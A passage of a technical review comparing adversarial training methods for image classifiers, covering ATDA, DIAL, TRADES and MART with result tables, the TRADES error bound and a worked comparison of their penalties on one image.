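|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.9 → 85.5 | 88.8 → 78.2 | 7.4 → 68.6 |
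| SVHN | 0.02 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 52.1 → 57.2 | 44.4 → 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.2 → 84.8 | 52.4 → 60.7 | 49.5 → 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 58.7 → 61.6 | 17.7 → 29.3 | 18.0 → 26.2 |

ATDA's gain on Fashion-MNIST was large because it mostly prevented catastrophic overfitting. Standard training showed the pattern of this failure, scoring 88.8% under FGSM but 7.4% under PGD. On the other datasets, the standard networks had not collapsed, and ATDA still added about eight or nine points under PGD.

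ATDA helped less consistently against black-box attacks. On PGD examples made with another network, it was 3.6 points more accurate than standard training on Fashion-MNIST, about as accurate on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points less accurate on SVHN.

To find out which terms mattered, Song and colleagues trained networks with only some of them. CORAL and MMD, which they did not test separately, together accounted for most of the improvement. The margin loss usually helped, but not reliably across datasets, and adding it to the other two terms made only a slight difference.

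The ATDA paper also reports how steep the loss is at clean test images, measured by the average length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, this loss sensitivity was 6.56 for ordinary training, 1.61 for standard one-step training and 0.90 for ATDA. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 5.84, 5.52 and 0.49. We would expect a robust network to have a flatter loss, but gradient masking can also flatten the loss at the clean image, so low sensitivity could be due to either.

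Another measurement casts some doubt on the idea behind ATDA. On Fashion-MNIST, the MMD distance between clean test images (the source domain) and FGSM-perturbed ones (the target domain) was 2.17 for an ordinary network and 5.35 for the standard one-step network. Yet the one-step network, despite its larger distance, classified 88.8% of the FGSM images correctly, compared with only 8.3% for the ordinary network. ATDA reduced the distance to 0.005, which is unsurprising because its loss penalises nearly the same quantity.

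### The PGD version

Song and colleagues also combined the three terms with training on ten-step PGD examples, in a method they called PATDA. Compared with plain PGD training, PATDA raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 53.0% to 60.2% and left clean accuracy at 83.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 24.0% to 30.9%, and clean accuracy rose by four points. On Fashion-MNIST, PATDA was about a point worse under PGD and two points worse on clean images. On SVHN, both methods failed to learn, scoring 19.6% on clean images and under every attack, as a network would if it gave every image the same label.

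Song and colleagues' baselines are hard to trust because their SVHN and CIFAR networks were small, with only two convolutional layers for SVHN, and they themselves suggest that PGD training needs networks with more parameters. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training scored lower under PGD than one-step ATDA did, although PGD training is usually the stronger method. The FGSM baseline may also have been weak, since Kurakin and colleagues had poor results when they trained on FGSM examples made with predicted labels. At the same budget, Mehouachi and Jabari's much larger network, trained with plain FGSM, did better under AutoAttack than ATDA did under PGD.

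The attacks were also fairly easy to resist. The CIFAR-10 budget was 4/255, half the usual 8/255, and the PGD test always started from the clean image. AutoAttack did not yet exist. The results therefore show that the three terms made small networks more robust to modest attacks, but not whether they would help at 8/255.

### The 2020 re-test

ATDA failed when the perturbation budget was larger. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) tested it at 0.3 on MNIST, 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets are twice those in the original ATDA experiments. They attacked each network with 40 PGD steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, starting from either the clean image or a random point nearby.

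| Dataset | Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, clean start (%) | PGD, random start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ATDA | 97.55 | 96.37 | 42.34 | 33.14 |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.01 | 97.03 | 94.04 | 94.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ATDA | 84.64 | 83.59 | 25.81 | 23.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 87.14 | 75.82 | 64.59 | 69.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATDA | 89.11 | 65.77 | 8.02 | 8.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 81.08 | 56.08 | 46.73 | 46.74 |

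ATDA had higher FGSM accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but much lower PGD accuracy on every dataset, so its extra terms did not prevent catastrophic overfitting. This does not contradict the original results, since plain FGSM training can also work at 4/255 and collapse at 8/255.

The learning rate also made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues reduced it from 0.001 to 0.0001 on MNIST, accuracy under FGSM rose from 96.37% to 98.03%, but accuracy under 30-step random-start PGD fell from 54.75% to 1.23%. They argue that a smaller learning rate should find an equally good or better solution, so the loss itself must be unsuitable. That doesn't strictly follow, because a different learning rate can lead to a different solution. But the results do suggest that a network can do well on the ATDA loss with almost no robustness to PGD.

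Liu and colleagues added the three terms to training on iterative examples that start from the clean image, to separate the terms' effect from FGSM's. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the terms left accuracy against the same attack unchanged or slightly lower, and they reduced accuracy under random-start PGD, especially when λ was 0.15 or more. Their explanation is that random starts break the statistical assumptions behind the terms. PATDA's gains on CIFAR count against this, since its training also used random starts. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Song and colleagues also found no benefit on Fashion-MNIST, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on CIFAR.

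Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival one-step method, which carries perturbations over from one epoch to the next. It reached 43.78% accuracy under random-start PGD on CIFAR-10 and trained about a fifth faster than ATDA. Because they had an interest in the outcome, their comparison calls for some caution, but ATDA's score of 8% is hard to interpret more favourably.

### ATDA under AutoAttack

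ATDA did better in a later comparison but was still well behind plain adversarial training. In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021) trained the same large CIFAR-10 network with several methods and tested them at a perturbation size of 0.031, about 8/255. ATDA scored 76.91% on clean images, 43.27% under PGD-20 and 40.08% under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training scored 85.10%, 56.28% and 51.52%.

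This network did not collapse, probably because it was trained with a different attack. Levi and colleagues used the same settings for every method, including ten attack steps during training, so their version of ATDA was probably closer to PATDA. Its accuracy was only about three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, so most of its measured robustness seems real. But the extra terms apparently did more harm than good, unless other settings would have suited them better.

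ATDA did better on MNIST, with 93.31% accuracy under AutoAttack against 88.50% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it also had the lowest accuracy of the five methods on all 18 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as fog, blur and noise. Its lower clean accuracy explains part of this, but the result is still disappointing for a method meant to generalise to unfamiliar perturbations.

### Learning the alignment

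Levi and colleagues kept the idea of two domains but replaced the fixed statistics with a learned test. Their method, DIAL, adds a small domain classifier that looks at the network's internal features and predicts whether an image is clean or perturbed. The domain classifier learns to tell the two apart, while the main network learns features that make this difficult. A gradient reversal layer does this by flipping the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the main network. The loss for the main network is

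L(θ, x, y) + λ · R − r · (L_domain(x) + L_domain(x'))

where R is either the label loss on the perturbed image or the KL divergence between the two outputs, and r sets the strength of the reversal.

With the KL divergence, removing the domain classifier leaves TRADES, so comparing the two isolates the effect of alignment. Adding the classifier raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 53.75% on CIFAR-10, from 24.92% to 25.87% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.5% to 51.0% on SVHN. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations below 0.2 points, so the gains look real but small.

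*Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger gain from a similar design that also trains the discriminator to recognise classes. On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, a small ResNet scored 71.59% under PGD, compared with 54.85% for TRADES. This figure is hard to believe, partly because the method scored 73.8% at 4/255, so nearly doubling the attacker's budget lowered accuracy by only about two points. The best adversarially trained network in the 2025 *DDAD* comparison, which was far larger and used extra data, reached only 66.56% under AutoAttack. Hou and colleagues tested only with FGSM and two versions of PGD, and gradient masking seems the most likely explanation for their result.

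*Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also matches means and covariances, but computes them across the positions within a single image, using the network's internal features. It aligns each perturbed image with a slightly altered version of its own original. This avoids the main weakness of batch statistics, which don't record which perturbed image belongs to which original. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its ResNet-18 scored 86.83% on clean images and 52.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.45% and 48.88% for TRADES. The method also includes a KL term, a search for harmful features and a penalty on gradient differences, so the overall gain cannot be credited to alignment alone.

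### Does closing the gap make a network robust?

The best theoretical argument for alignment is a bound in *DDAD*. For a classifier with two classes,

error on perturbed images ≤ error on clean images + d₁

d₁ = 2 · max over sets B of |P_clean(B) − P_pert(B)|

Here P_clean(B) is the probability that a clean image falls in the set B. In the proof, B is the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, and its probability can differ between the two distributions by at most d₁/2. The proof requires that a perturbation never change an image's true label.

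The bound gives ATDA little support, however, because d₁ measures the distance between the images, while ATDA aligns their logits. The argument fails for logits because a perturbed image of a cat can have the same logits as a clean image of a dog but a different correct label. The bound also covers only one distribution of perturbed images at a time, so a small distance for FGSM examples guarantees nothing about PGD examples.

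The DDAD method follows the theory more closely by changing the images and leaving the classifier unchanged. It uses kernel MMD to detect batches of perturbed images and to train a denoiser that cleans them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 94.16% on clean images and 67.53% under a 200-step PGD attack on the whole system. But detection needs batches of about 100 images. If only a few are perturbed, the detector often treats the whole batch as clean, and the perturbed images reach the undefended classifier without being denoised.

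Work on batch normalisation also gives reason to doubt that the gap between domains makes adversarial examples harmful. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) treated clean and perturbed images as two domains, but instead of aligning them, it gave each its own batch normalisation. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the apparent gap between the two sets of statistics came from each branch learning its own scale and shift parameters. When both branches used the same parameters, the statistics nearly coincided.

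They then compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, 16/255, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Both shifted the statistics of internal layers away from their clean-image values by similar amounts, but accuracy was 86.6% under noise and zero under attack. The shift may be larger at the logits, where ATDA measures it. Still, the experiment shows that similar shifts in a network's average activations can come with very different losses of accuracy.

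Zhang and colleagues propose treating clean accuracy and robustness as two tasks that compete for one network. At a perturbation size of 16/255, training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images with shared batch normalisation gave 93.70% clean accuracy and 0.48% under AutoAttack. Separate batch normalisation gave 61.84% and 22.51% when the branch for perturbed images was used at test time. Keeping the shared normalisation and adding a KL term between the outputs for each image and its perturbed version gave 68.86% and 23.60%. Matching outputs image by image therefore did slightly better than separating the domains. TRADES, which appeared a few months after ATDA, uses a KL term of this kind.

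## TRADES: natural error, boundary error and the loss built on them

TRADES, like ALP, compares the network's output on each image with its output on the perturbed version, but the second term of its loss comes from a theorem about classification error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) divided a classifier's mistakes under attack into two kinds and looked for a loss that would bound both. The theorem covers only part of the loss used in training, but the method has held up well. The accuracy of its main CIFAR-10 network fell by only 3.5 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD-20.

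### Two kinds of error

In a two-class example, a classifier predicts "cat" when its score f(x) is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The classifier is correct on x when f(x)·y is positive. Its natural error is the share of clean inputs it misclassifies, and its robust error is the share of inputs x for which it misclassifies some x' within the perturbation budget around x.

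An input can count towards robust error in two ways. Either the classifier already gets x wrong, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything, or it gets x right but the decision boundary is close enough for the attacker to push x across it. The share of inputs in the second group is the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The same counting works for any number of classes. Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network, trained with a weight of β = 6 on the consistency term, correctly classified 84.92% of clean images and 56.61% of images under PGD-20 attack. The table compares its errors with those of Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack.

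| Network | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.08 | 28.31 | 43.39 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.70 | 40.26 | 52.96 |

TRADES's error on clean images was 2.4 percentage points higher, but its boundary error was 12 points lower. PGD-20 can miss adversarial examples, so the true boundary errors may be higher than measured.

### The striped example

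Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε. Inputs in the first stripe are dogs, those in the second are cats, and the labels keep alternating. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes.

The most accurate classifier follows the stripes exactly and has a natural error of 0. But every input is within ε of a stripe of the other class, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always predicts "cat" is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross, so its robust error is also 1/2.

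No classifier can have a lower robust error here, because inputs exactly ε apart in neighbouring stripes have opposite labels. To classify one of them correctly under every allowed perturbation, the classifier must give the other the same label, which is wrong for that input.

The example depends on a perturbation budget large enough to change an input's true class. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a perturbation of 8/255, so the example does not establish whether image classifiers face the same conflict.

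Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of inputs near the boundary under certain bell-shaped distributions. If a classifier labels half of the inputs "cat" and half "dog", the share within a small distance ε of its boundary is at least proportional to ε. A straight boundary through a normal distribution attains this minimum. These distributions have no gaps. If cats and dogs instead form well-separated clusters, a boundary between them may have no inputs near it.

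### Calibrated losses

Training cannot minimise these errors directly. Each input counts as 0 or 1, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the error unchanged and the gradient is zero. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss φ(f(x)·y), which is large when the score has the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues' examples include the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + exp(−α)).

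A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to the right decisions. Suppose that 70% of inputs exactly like x are cats. The average hinge loss for a score α is then

0.7 · max(1 − α, 0) + 0.3 · max(1 + α, 0)

Its lowest value is 0.6, at α = 1. If the score cannot be positive, the lowest value is 1, at α = 0. The lowest expected loss is therefore 0.4 higher for "dog" than for "cat". A loss is classification-calibrated if its lowest expected value is always higher for the wrong decision than for the right one, except where the two classes are equally likely.

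In 2006, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed that if a classifier's natural error exceeds the lowest possible natural error by θ, its average surrogate loss must exceed the lowest possible loss by at least ψ(θ), where the function ψ depends on the surrogate loss. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess loss of 0.03 means that the excess error is at most 3 percentage points. The logistic loss gives a much weaker guarantee. Its ψ(0.2) is about 0.029, so the same excess loss allows about 20 percentage points of excess error.

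### Theorem 3.1

Write R_rob, R_nat and R_bdy for the robust, natural and boundary errors, R_φ for the average surrogate loss, and a star for the lowest possible value. Theorem 3.1 is

R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + R_bdy

≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + E[ max over x' of φ( f(x')·f(x)/λ ) ]

The bound holds for every classifier, every distribution of inputs and every positive λ. The first inequality follows because robust error is natural error plus boundary error, and the ψ⁻¹ term limits how far natural error can exceed its lowest possible value.

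The second inequality replaces boundary error with a quantity that has useful gradients:

1. Boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right. Count every input near the boundary instead. The total can only rise, and computing it no longer requires labels.
2. An input is near the boundary if some x' within the budget has a score of the opposite sign, which makes f(x')·f(x) negative.
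3. The losses that Zhang and colleagues list equal 1 at zero and rise as the argument falls. So φ is at least 1 wherever the product is negative, and it is never below 0 elsewhere. Its average worst value is therefore at least the share of inputs near the boundary.

Suppose the clean score is 2, λ is 1 and φ is the logistic loss. If the attacker can lower the score only to 1, the input is safe and contributes φ(2) ≈ 0.18 to the bound. If the attacker can lower it to −1, the input counts as one boundary error but contributes φ(−2) ≈ 3.07, so the bound can be well above the true error.

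Zhang and colleagues checked how loose the bound is by training a network with the hinge loss to tell 1s from 3s on MNIST, at ε = 0.1. The bound exceeded the measured robust error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, a gap they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice as large.

### The matching lower bound

Zhang and colleagues call their bound the tightest possible because of Theorem 3.2. For any θ between 0 and 1, they construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the robust error exceeds the lowest natural error by θ and the bound is almost exact. Nobody can therefore improve the bound for all distributions and classifiers at once, but it may still be far too high for a particular network and set of photographs.

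The construction also has little to do with robustness. It uses two inputs, both more likely to be cats than dogs, and a classifier that always predicts "dog", so its boundary error is zero.

Suppose the probability of a cat is 0.7 at both inputs. Always answering "dog" is wrong 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the best classifier, so θ is 0.4. With the hinge loss and a score just below zero, the excess loss is also almost exactly 0.4, and a small enough λ makes the second term of the bound disappear. Theorem 3.2 therefore shows that the bound on natural error is tight, but it does not show how tight the bound on boundary error is when that error is large.

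### From the theorem to the training loss

The loss that researchers usually call TRADES is

−ln p_y(x) + β · max over x' of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') )

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and β stands for 1/λ. It differs from the bound in several ways. The theorem is about two classes, while the loss handles any number. Zhang and colleagues also left out ψ⁻¹ to keep the method simple, and rely on λ to make up for it. For the logistic loss, ψ⁻¹ turns 0.03 into 0.20, so leaving it out changes the balance between the two terms considerably.

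The training loss also uses λ differently from the theorem. In the theorem, λ is inside φ, and any positive value gives a valid bound. The training loss multiplies the whole second term by β = 1/λ, and a small enough β can make that term smaller than the boundary error. Finally, training searches for the maximum with a few PGD steps and may not find it, so the loss it minimises can be lower than the true worst case.

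The switch to KL divergence matters more. Zhang and colleagues write the second term as a cross-entropy between the two outputs, but later papers define TRADES with the KL divergence, including the one in which Teymourian and colleagues introduced SORA. The two quantities are closely related:

cross-entropy = entropy of p(x) + KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') )

The attack finds the same x' whether it maximizes the KL divergence or the cross-entropy, because they differ only by the entropy of the clean output, which doesn't depend on x'. But only the cross-entropy bounds the boundary error. Suppose a two-class network gives a cat picture a cat probability of 0.51 and the attacker lowers it to 0.49. The prediction changes, so the picture counts towards the boundary error, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008, while the cross-entropy is 0.694. For any number of classes, the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈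 0.693 when the predicted class changes, so dividing it by ln 2 gives a valid upper bound.

The KL divergence may still be the better choice in practice. Training on the cross-entropy would add a penalty on the entropy of the clean predictions, weighted by β, and Carmon and colleagues found that minimising entropy in a similar loss badly damaged robustness. The theorem is better understood as the motivation for TRADES than as a guarantee for networks trained with it.

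A further difficulty is that calibration concerns errors on clean inputs. Suppose all inputs lie within ε of one another and a coin flip decides every label. Always answering "cat" gives a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. A network that gives a cat probability of 0.501 at some inputs and 0.499 at others has a robust error of 1, because an attacker can always reach an input that the network misclassifies. Yet its TRADES loss is almost as low as possible, because the label loss is close to ln 2 and the KL divergence is close to zero. The min-max objective with cross-entropy fails in the same way.

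Coin-flip labels are an extreme case, but theorists have since studied the general question. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) briefly reviews this work. Frank and Niles-Weed developed a theory of when adversarial training with surrogate losses has a solution. Awasthi and colleagues studied whether minimising the surrogate also minimises the robust error, a property called consistency. Frank then identified conditions under which the best robust classifier is unique. It is not unique in the coin-flip example, where always answering "cat" and always answering "dog" are equally good.

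### The training algorithm

One update of TRADES runs as follows:

1. Set x' to x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to x', of the divergence between the outputs on x and x'. Move each pixel value one step along the sign of this gradient, then return any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. Do this K times.
3. Add the label loss on x to β times the divergence, and update the weights to reduce the total.

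On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, with K = 10 steps of 0.007 each. Ten steps of that size are enough to cross the allowed range from one end to the other.

The noise in step 1 is only about a quarter of one brightness level, but the attack cannot start without it. As with VAT, the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so PGD would never move away from it and the second term would contribute nothing to training. VAT handles this by measuring curvature, whereas TRADES starts slightly away from the minimum and follows the gradient from there. Attack libraries use the same method, including Torchattacks, whose code also starts a KL attack from noise of 0.001.

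As in VAT, the random start can also determine whether the attack harms or helps the prediction. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.02 and a clean cat score of 2.2. If the noise happens to lower the score slightly, PGD keeps lowering it, to about 0.3, and the KL divergence reaches 0.27. If the noise raises the score, PGD keeps raising it, to about 4.1, and the divergence reaches only 0.10. In a deep network, later PGD steps can change direction.

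In step 3, Zhang and colleagues take the gradient through both the clean and adversarial outputs, so TRADES, like ALP, can reduce its second term partly by making clean predictions less confident.

### The effect of β

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β between 0.1 and 5 and tested each network with PGD-20 at 0.031. The boundary error here is the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

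| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

Raising β at first improves robust accuracy by more than it reduces clean accuracy, but at higher values it improves it by less. As β rose from 0.1 to 1, the network lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 18.2 points of robust accuracy. From 4 to 5, it lost 1.2 points and gained 0.4, and the robust accuracies at these settings had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Boundary error was still falling, but natural error was rising by nearly as much.

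On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop is small because the task is easier. The sweep varies only one setting of one method, so it does not establish that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, although they read it as confirming their theory of a trade-off.

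### Main results

For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a much larger network, WRN-34-10, and set β to 1 or 6. They compared TRADES with Mądry and colleagues' network and with networks they trained themselves using two other regularisation methods. One was stability training, a 2016 method that also penalises differences between outputs but makes x' with random noise. The other added a label loss on PGD examples to the label loss on clean images, as Kurakin and colleagues had done with simpler attacks.

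| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with random noise | 94.64 | 0.15 |
| Label losses on clean and PGD examples | 85.25 | 45.89 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

Stability training, a useful control, also rewards agreement between outputs, but without a search for harmful perturbations it left the network with almost no robustness. With β = 1, the TRADES network beat Mądry and colleagues' network on both clean accuracy and robustness, so TRADES did more than exchange one for the other.

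Zhang and colleagues increased the attack on the β = 6 network from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps, which reduced its accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Other kinds of attack reduced it further. The team invites outsiders to attack the released network and publishes the results on the project's code page. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 53.08%, and the strongest attack listed, from December 2020, reduced it to 52.92%, so several independent attacks give nearly the same accuracy. The boundary error rises from 28.31% under PGD-20 to 31.84% under AutoAttack.

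The released MNIST network lost a similar amount of accuracy. It scored 96.07% under 40 PGD steps at ε = 0.3, 92.58% under Square Attack and 92.46% under the strongest attack. Neither network's accuracy collapsed as the released ALP network's had, although *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines less dependable training runs.

TRADES also kept most of its lead over Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, at 9.0 points compared with 9.6 under PGD-20. But that network was two years old, and much of the lead seems to come from other training details. When Levi and colleagues trained the same type of network with plain adversarial training, it reached 51.52% under AutoAttack, only 1.6 points below TRADES.

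The choice of when to stop training also affects measured robustness. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) reported results for both the best and the final version of each WRN-34-10 network. Under PGD-20, TRADES scored 56.40% at its best and 53.16% at the end of training, while plain adversarial training scored 52.68% and 49.31%. TRADES led by almost four points in both cases, but comparing its best version with the final version of plain adversarial training would have widened the lead to about seven points.

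Zhang and colleagues' TRADES entry finished first of 1,995 submissions in the robust model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Entrants had to defend a Tiny ImageNet classifier against attackers who could see only its predicted labels. The organisers measured how large an L2 perturbation the five best untargeted attacks needed to fool each model, and the winning entry's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. This result is encouraging because outsiders designed the attacks, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss, since the entries could also differ in their networks and training data.

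### Misclassified examples and MART

The bound on the boundary error starts by counting all inputs near the decision boundary, including those the classifier gets wrong. The TRADES loss therefore penalizes differences between the network's predictions on an image and on its perturbed copies even when the image is misclassified, which encourages the network to repeat its mistake on the copies.

Suppose a network gives a cat picture a cat probability of only 0.20, and an attacker can move the score by 1.8 in either direction. Lowering the score reduces the cat probability to 0.04 and gives a KL divergence of 0.18. Raising it increases the probability to 0.60 and gives a divergence of 0.34. The attack that maximises the divergence therefore raises the score, which corrects the prediction. The second term then pulls the output on the perturbed picture back towards "dog". It also pulls the clean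 output towards "cat", as does the label loss, so the net effect is not obvious, but with β = 6 the second term has a lot of influence.

It would be natural to respond by switching the term off for misclassified images. Wang and colleagues' experiments point the other way. They first trained a small CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then took the misclassified 13% and an equally large set of correctly classified images, and retrained the network several times, treating one of the two sets differently each time:

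- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified set unperturbed reduced it only slightly.
- Perturbing the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference, but doing so for the correctly classified set reduced robust accuracy.
- Adding a KL term between clean and perturbed outputs helped on both sets, and helped more on the misclassified images.

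Wang and colleagues suggest that the label loss alone may ask too much on these images, since the network cannot classify them correctly even when they are clean. Keeping the output stable is an easier goal. Their method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), therefore strengthens the tie where the network is wrong:

BCE(p(x'), y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here λ is an ordinary weight, like β in TRADES. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is 0.1 for a cat picture with a clean cat probability of 0.90, and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.20. The first term is a boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed image:

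BCE = −ln p_y(x') − ln( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x') )

Its second part penalises confidence in the most likely wrong class. If the model gives cat and dog a probability of 0.50 each on the perturbed input, each part is 0.69.

MART answers the objection mainly through changes outside the KL term. It applies the label loss to x', so training always penalises misclassifying the perturbed image. It also chooses x' by maximising the ordinary label loss. In the example above, the attack would lower the cat probability from 0.20 to 0.04, and the KL term would then pull the perturbed output up towards 0.20, which is the right direction. However, this way of choosing x' may not be the main reason for MART's results. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from using the KL divergence to choose x' instead, but they did not describe a large drop in performance either.

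With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MART scored 83.07% on clean images and 55.57% under PGD-20, compared with 82.90% and 50.25% for TRADES. This comparison probably overstates MART's advantage, because the two TRADES figures are identical to those in Zhang and colleagues' sweep at β = 4 and may well come from that earlier paper, not from a network trained under the same conditions. On the larger WRN-34-10, the best MART network scored 58.56% under PGD-20, 2.2 points more than TRADES, with almost the same clean accuracy. Under a PGD attack on the gap between logits, it scored 54.58%, against 51.98% for TRADES.

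The boosted cross-entropy accounts for part of this, because replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy substantially lowered robust accuracy. Removing the factor 1 − p_y(x) also lowered it. Wang and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking with black-box attacks or SPSA. However, they did not test with AutoAttack, and SPSA had failed to reveal the weakness of logit squeezing.

Researchers still disagree about which images training should emphasize. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* keeps the basic form of TRADES but uses a different upper bound on the boundary error, which puts more weight on less robust images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied correctly classified images that an attacker can cause to be misclassified with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. These images count towards boundary error, but reducing their perturbations during training hardly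 affected the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images did substantial damage.

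## The four regularisers compared on the same inputs

VAT, ALP, ATDA and TRADES differ in several design choices, so their published accuracies cannot show which choice matters. Computing their penalties on the same logits isolates one choice, the measure of disagreement between clean and perturbed outputs, and shows which failures each measure misses.

### Design choices

The table gives the settings of each method's main version. The last row gives the total number of backward passes, with one for each attack step and one for each version of the image in the weight update, assuming ten attack steps for ALP and TRADES.

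| Design choice | VAT | ALP | ATDA | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the term compares | Probabilities, image by image | Logits, image by image | Logit means and covariances of a batch; logits and class centres | Probabilities, image by image |
| Measure of difference | KL divergence | Squared distance | Absolute differences; softplus margin | KL divergence |
| What the attack maximises | KL divergence | Label loss | Label loss for the predicted label | KL divergence |
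| Does the attack use the correct label? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does gradient flow through the clean output? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does x' also get a label loss? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Norm | L2 | L∞ | L∞ | L∞ |
| Attack steps | 1 | 10 (40 on MNIST) | 1 | 10 (40 on MNIST) |
| Backward passes per image | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

(On ImageNet, ALP uses a targeted attack instead.)

Zhang and colleagues say that TRADES and ALP differ fundamentally in how the attack finds x' and in which distance the penalty uses. ALP also normally includes a label loss on x', which TRADES lacks. But the released ALP network that Engstrom and colleagues broke was trained without that loss, so its objective differed from TRADES only in the attack and the distance. Those two choices may therefore matter a lot, although the ALP and TRADES networks also differed in dataset and perturbation budget.

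The long attacks take up most of the training time. Kannan and colleagues needed about six days on 53 GPUs to train on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) timed several methods on CIFAR-10 using the same four GPUs. TRADES took 17 hours 49 minutes and plain adversarial training took 10 hours 51 minutes. They ran each method's official code, so some of the difference may come from the implementations.

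### One image

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and gives a clean cat picture the logits (3, 1, 0). Its probabilities are (0.84, 0.11, 0.04). The perturbed picture x' has logits (1, 2, 0) and probabilities (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), so the prediction changes from cat to dog. In training, each method would search for its own x', but here all four use the same one.

VAT and TRADES both use the KL divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one:

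0.844 ln(0.844/0.245) + 0.114 ln(0.114/0.665) + 0.042 ln(0.042/0.090) = 1.044 − 0.201 − 0.032 = 0.811

It is 0.938 in the reverse direction. ALP's squared distance is 2² + 1² + 0² = 5. For ATDA, a batch of one image has no covariance, and the mean term is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.

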